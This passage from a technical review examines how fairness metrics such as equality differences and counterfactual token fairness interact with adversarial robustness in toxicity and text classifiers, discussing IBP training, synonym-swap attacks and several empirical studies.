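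The FPED of 0.005 supports the same reading. Divided among the groups, it means that false positive rates differ from the overall rate by an average of about a tenth of a percentage point or less. Rates that similar are most likely all close to zero. The gender-pair result also fits, because the pairs left the TPED of IBP almost unchanged (0.179 and 0.175), and the whole increase in EOdds came from false positives. A network that had begun to flag more comments would show this pattern, and its AUC was also higher.

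The TPED can also shrink while the ratio between the groups' detection rates stays the same. In the earlier example, a classifier caught 70% of toxic comments about men and 50% of those about women. If it flags fewer comments and both rates halve, to 35% and 25%, the TPED falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Toxic comments about men are still 1.4 times as likely to be caught as those about women.

The tuning procedure made this kind of solution attractive. Pruksachatkun and colleagues chose learning rates and other settings to minimise

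$$\text{FPED} + \text{TPED} + (1 - \text{certified accuracy}) + (1 - \text{task performance})$$

With AUC as the measure of task performance, a classifier that never predicts "toxic" scores about 0 + 0 + 0.08 + 0.5 = 0.58, where lower is better. The ordinary convolutional network scores 1.28, and IBP scores 0.34.

They also used LIME, a tool that estimates each word's contribution to a prediction, to find the five most influential words in each comment. Gender terms appeared among these words 37 times for the ordinary network and 23 times for the IBP network. These counts cover only the 488 comments that the ordinary network had wrongly flagged and the IBP network had passed, not any toxic comments that the IBP network may have missed.

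The SAFER result on Jigsaw is less suspicious, because an FPED of 0.144 means the network still flags quite a few harmless comments. Both of SAFER's equality differences fell by about half, which could reflect more equal treatment or lower rates overall. Setting each network's threshold so that they all flag the same share of comments would distinguish between these explanations.

### How robustness and fairness evaluations differ

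The same network can look good on one kind of evaluation and bad on another because the evaluations count different things:

| | Robustness to word swaps | Counterfactual token fairness gap | Equality differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that count | Listed synonyms, often several at once | One identity term for another | None |
| Summary over edits | Worst case | Average | Not applicable |
| What counts as failure | A wrong label | A change in score | Unequal error rates |
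| Unit of comparison | A text and its variants | A text and its copies | Groups of different texts |
| Needs correct labels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Test of generalisation | Attacks absent from training | Identity terms absent from training | Texts from another source |

Consider a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 that gives a harmless comment a toxicity score of 0.40, and suppose there are ten possible swaps. If nine of them move the score by 0.01 and one raises it to 0.70, the average gap is

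$$\frac{9 \times 0.01 + 0.30}{10} = 0.039$$

This gap is well below the average of 0.140 that Garg and colleagues measured on non-toxic comments after ordinary training. But the classifier isn't robust on this comment, because one swap gets it flagged. If all ten swaps instead lowered the score to 0.10, the gap would be 0.30, more than twice that average, but the classifier would be robust on the comment because the label would never change.

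Which result matters more depends on how a platform uses the classifier. If the platform deletes every comment above the threshold, only the first case does harm. If it sorts comments by score and shows the least toxic ones first, the second case also does harm, because the swapped copies would rank near the top and the original comment would rank below them.

The results of a label-based evaluation also depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, no swap in the first case would change the label. When Achara and Chhabra raised the threshold for commercial moderation services from 0.5 to 0.7, the services' group fairness scores sometimes improved and sometimes got worse.

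An evaluation of identity swaps could report the worst case alongside the average. The average is useful for judging how a group fares in general, and the worst case suits an attacker who can choose the wording. But the worst case also matters without an attacker, because people don't pick their identity at random from a list. If only one group's term causes an error, someone in that group meets the error every time they mention it.

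### Unseen attacks, unseen terms and unseen sentences

Robustness tests often use attacks that were absent from training, and Garg and colleagues similarly held out 12 identity terms. Both kinds of test start from a fixed set of test sentences. *Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) examines sentences just outside that set.

Their method first changes a few words of a test sentence, using a language model to keep it natural, though its meaning may change. It then swaps one word for a listed synonym and checks whether the label changes. One test sentence compared a film to "a bad high school production of grease". A network with IBP training gave the sentence the same label when "bad" became "unhealthy". After "grease" became "musicals", the same swap changed the label from negative to positive.

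Zhang and colleagues ran this search against convolutional networks and transformers with certified training, using film-review sentences from SST-2. Standard attacks on the original sentences succeeded 23.0% to 71.6% of the time. The new search found a vulnerable sentence near at least 96.0% of the test sentences, after changing 1.3 words on average.

The result shows that a certificate for a test sentence doesn't extend to a slightly different one. It doesn't mean that the networks fail on 96% of ordinary sentences, because the search tries many neighbours and a single failure is enough. Any classifier that separates positive from negative reviews must change its prediction somewhere as the words change, and a single synonym may flip the prediction for a sentence close to that point.

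The test for identity terms uses the same neighbours, but it measures how much a swap such as "gay" for "straight" shifts the average prediction over all these constructed sentences. This can reveal a consistent bias that a small test set misses because few of its sentences contain the term.

Robustly trained models can also fail on kinds of edit they weren't trained against. *When to Trust AI* (2023), a review of certification methods, cites a study in which models trained with IBP weren't robust to changes in syntax and meaning. Tests of such changes cover features like simple negation and sarcasm, which a list of synonyms doesn't capture.

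### Who decides that the label should stay the same

Whoever builds a synonym list usually decides which words count as equivalent, and human judges can check the results. Identity swaps also require a moral judgement about which differences should matter. Pruksachatkun and colleagues treat "waiter" and "waitress" as having the same meaning for both of their tasks, which seems reasonable for occupations. Toxicity is harder because of asymmetric counterfactuals, where swapping the identity term can change the correct label. Equality differences don't require this judgement about swaps because they are computed on real comments, each with its own label, but they depend on the annotators who assigned those labels.

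*Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2024; final version at the KDD data-mining conference, 2026) uses a language model to determine which word substitutes are acceptable. The model, which is trained to judge implication, estimates the probability that the original word implies the substitute and the probability that the substitute implies the original. A substitute is acceptable if the product of the two probabilities is at least 0.8.

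This test is stricter than one based on embedding similarity. "China" and "Guangzhou" belong to a group of word pairs with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 but an average implication score of 0.08. On the Adult dataset of personal records, which Li and colleagues turned into short descriptions, the same models withstood 69.4% of attacks under the implication test and 51.3% under a similarity test with the same cut-off.

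For identity terms, however, the implication test cannot reject any pair. Li and colleagues hide the identity terms before comparing the two texts, which makes the texts identical, so even "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" would pass.

### Neither kind of fairness implies the other

A classifier can satisfy equalised odds and still fail on counterfactual pairs. Garg and colleagues explain that this can happen when two identity terms never appear in the same contexts. Suppose a forum mentions Muslims only in threads about politics and Christians only in threads about holidays. A classifier could label every existing comment correctly, giving both groups equal error rates, yet mislabel any comment about a holiday that mentions Muslims. Equalised odds would still hold because the test data contain no such comment.

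A classifier can also give both texts in every counterfactual pair the same score but violate equalised odds. Suppose it ignores identity terms and detects abuse only by swear words. If 90% of the abuse aimed at one group contains swear words but only 40% of the abuse aimed at another does, the true positive rates are 90% and 40%, whereas equalised odds requires them to be equal.

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) shows when counterfactual fairness and group fairness agree. Roughly, a counterfactually fair classifier uses only features of a text that group membership does not influence. Among texts with the same correct label, it treats groups equally only if those features are also unrelated to group membership. Online comments rarely meet this condition, since people discuss different groups in different settings and abuse them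 in different words.

The Jigsaw results are consistent with this. IBP with gender pairs certifies 91.2% of comments against every combination of listed synonyms and gender swaps. Plain IBP has no guarantee for gender swaps but scores better on EOdds. Part of the EOdds difference may come from how often the two networks flag comments. Many of the certified comments probably contain no gender term.

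A classifier can satisfy one group fairness metric and still fail another. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, prove that demographic parity, which requires equal flagging rates, does not limit the gap in true positive rates. Suppose half of the comments about each of two groups are toxic. For group A, a classifier flags 80% of the toxic comments and none of the harmless ones. For group B, it flags none of the toxic comments and 80% of the harmless ones. It flags 40% of the comments about each group, so demographic parity holds, but the true positive rates differ by 80 percentage points.

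### Later studies that measure both on text

Li and colleagues combine robustness and counterfactual fairness in a single requirement. A classifier must correctly label a text, its identity-swapped counterparts, and every version of these texts made with allowed synonyms. If the classifier's scores for all these texts are within $\epsilon$ of the correct answer, no two scores can differ by more than $2\epsilon$, so this form of robustness guarantees counterfactual fairness. The converse doesn't hold, because a classifier can give a text and its counterpart the same wrong label.

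The tests covered BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DeBERTa on datasets that included Jigsaw and Bias in Bios. Under attacks designed to make a model misclassify both texts in a pair in the same way, the fairness score stayed at 93.9% on average while robustness fell to 71.3%. Under attacks designed to change the prediction for only one text in the pair, robustness was 93.2% and fairness 81.9%. An evaluation with only one of the two metrics would therefore miss one of these failures.

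The best model also depended on the metric. DistilBERT was the most robust and BERT the fairest. DeBERTa did best on the combined requirement, and DistilBERT did worst. But the four robustness scores are within 1.7 points of each other and the fairness scores within 0.6, so these rankings may just be noise.

The attack's results also mix bias with ordinary sensitivity to wording. The attack may change "talk" to "discuss" in the man's biography and to "chat" in the woman's. If the labels then differ, the cause could be the synonyms rather than gender. When Li and colleagues made the attack use the same synonyms in both texts, the rate of failures in which only the counterpart was wrong fell from 18.0% to 7.9%. The lower figure is a better estimate of how much the identity term itself matters, though they present the higher one as evidence of a stronger attack.

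Retraining on attacked texts helped. Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 biographies from the training set, added the results to the training data and repeated the attack on new pairs from the test set:

| Failure on Bias in Bios, average of four models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original text right, counterpart wrong | 25.9% | 13.5% |
| Both wrong in the same way | 42.9% | 30.6% |
| Original text wrong, counterpart right | 31.5% | 15.5% |

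This result is the clearest sign so far that adversarial training on text can improve robustness and counterfactual fairness together. However, it covers only the attack used in training, and the comparison leaves out clean accuracy and error rates by group.

Achara and Chhabra measured the fairness and robustness of commercial moderation services. To test robustness, they had GPT-3.5 paraphrase comments and compared the share that each service flagged before and after. OpenAI's service, the least fair of the four in their tests, also had the largest change in that share on every dataset. After paraphrasing, it still flagged only 35% of the Reddit comments it had flagged before. Some of these changes were correct, since a manual check found that paraphrasing had made 16 of 100 harmful comments from Reddit and 19 of 200 from Jigsaw harmless.

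However, their robustness measure can hide errors. If paraphrasing removes the flag from ten comments and adds one to ten others, the share of flagged comments stays the same, so the measure is zero even though 20 labels changed. Google's service changed labels in both directions at similar rates, so it is probably less robust than it looks. Group rates have the same weakness in fairness evaluation, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

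### Defences that help some groups more

Furniturewala and Zubiaga looked at how much a defence helps each group. They attacked BERT and RoBERTa classifiers by perturbing embeddings and moving the result to the nearest real tokens. As a defence, they switched off the attention heads that contributed most to the errors. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions in the text. On attacked Jigsaw comments, this defence raised BERT's accuracy from 0% to 66.0%. One-step adversarial training reached 42.7% at its best epoch but fell to 10.9% one epoch later.

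Switching off two of BERT's attention heads raised its accuracy on attacked comments by 49.7 points for comments about Black people and 57.5 points for those about white people. The largest gains were for comments about Buddhists, Hindus and people with learning disabilities, but each group had fewer than 30 attacked comments. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that vulnerability to attack differs across groups.

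The rarity of toxic comments complicates this result too. Most of the attacked comments were harmless, and the attack had pushed them towards "toxic". Switching off heads that detect toxicity corrects these errors, but it also lets real abuse through. For RoBERTa, it lowered accuracy on unattacked text by only 1.7 points when 10% of the comments were toxic, but by 36.9 points when 90% were. These figures imply that the true positive rate fell by about 41 points and the false positive rate by about 3. The differences between groups may therefore partly reflect how many of each group's attacked comments were toxic. Furniturewala and Zubiaga also measured these differences using only attacks on the original networks, not new attacks on the altered ones.

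### When robust training widens gaps

Evidence that robust training can increase disparities comes mainly from images and tables of personal data. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained an image classifier with PGD. Its clean accuracy was 93% on cars but 65% on cats, and its accuracy under attack was 67% on cars and 17% on cats. The dataset had equal numbers of each class, and ordinary training didn't produce such a disparity. These classes aren't groups of people, but a toxicity classifier could have a similar problem if robust training reduces accuracy most on the harder or rarer class.

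Fairness methods can also make a classifier less robust. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes work in which fairness methods gave more weight to underrepresented groups but reduced the average distance between the training examples and the boundary between classes. A smaller perturbation is then enough to change the predicted label.

Rivas and Frank provide a direct test with groups of people. They predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year from the Adult dataset, without using sex as an input. The attack could change six numerical fields, such as age and working hours. The parity gap is the difference between men and women in the share predicted to earn more than $50,000, and the TPR gap is the men's true positive rate minus the women's. The figures are percentages or percentage points on unattacked data, averaged over three runs:

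| Model | Training | Balanced accuracy | Parity gap | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Ordinary | 76.5% | 19.0 | 12.2 |
| Logistic regression | PGD | 74.0% | 18.5 | 17.3 |
| Logistic regression | PGD with parity limit | 69.1% | 9.1 | −3.0 |
| Small neural network | Ordinary | 78.3% | 18.6 | 8.0 |
| Small neural network | PGD | 77.5% | 18.3 | 8.7 |
| Small neural network | PGD with parity limit | 74.3% | 10.0 | −8.7 |

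PGD training widened the average TPR gap by five points for logistic regression and by less than one for the neural network. The standard deviations across runs were four to five points, so even the larger increase is uncertain. The parity gap hardly changed for either model.

Chai and Wang (2023), in *To be Robust and to be Fair*, argue instead that robustness and fairness support each other. They consider attacks that try to widen group gaps and attacks that try to cause errors, and prove that robustness to one kind helps against the other. This is compatible with the results of Rivas and Frank, because it concerns how much a gap grows under attack, not how large it was beforehand. In their logistic regression, the attack widened the parity gap by 4.9 points after ordinary training but by only 0.7 after PGD training. The gap of about 18.5 points on unattacked data remained.

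To reduce that gap, Rivas and Frank trained the models with a limit on the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities. This halved the parity gap, which would look like an improvement if reported alone, but it also reversed the gap in true positive rates, so the models now correctly identified high-earning women more often than high-earning men.
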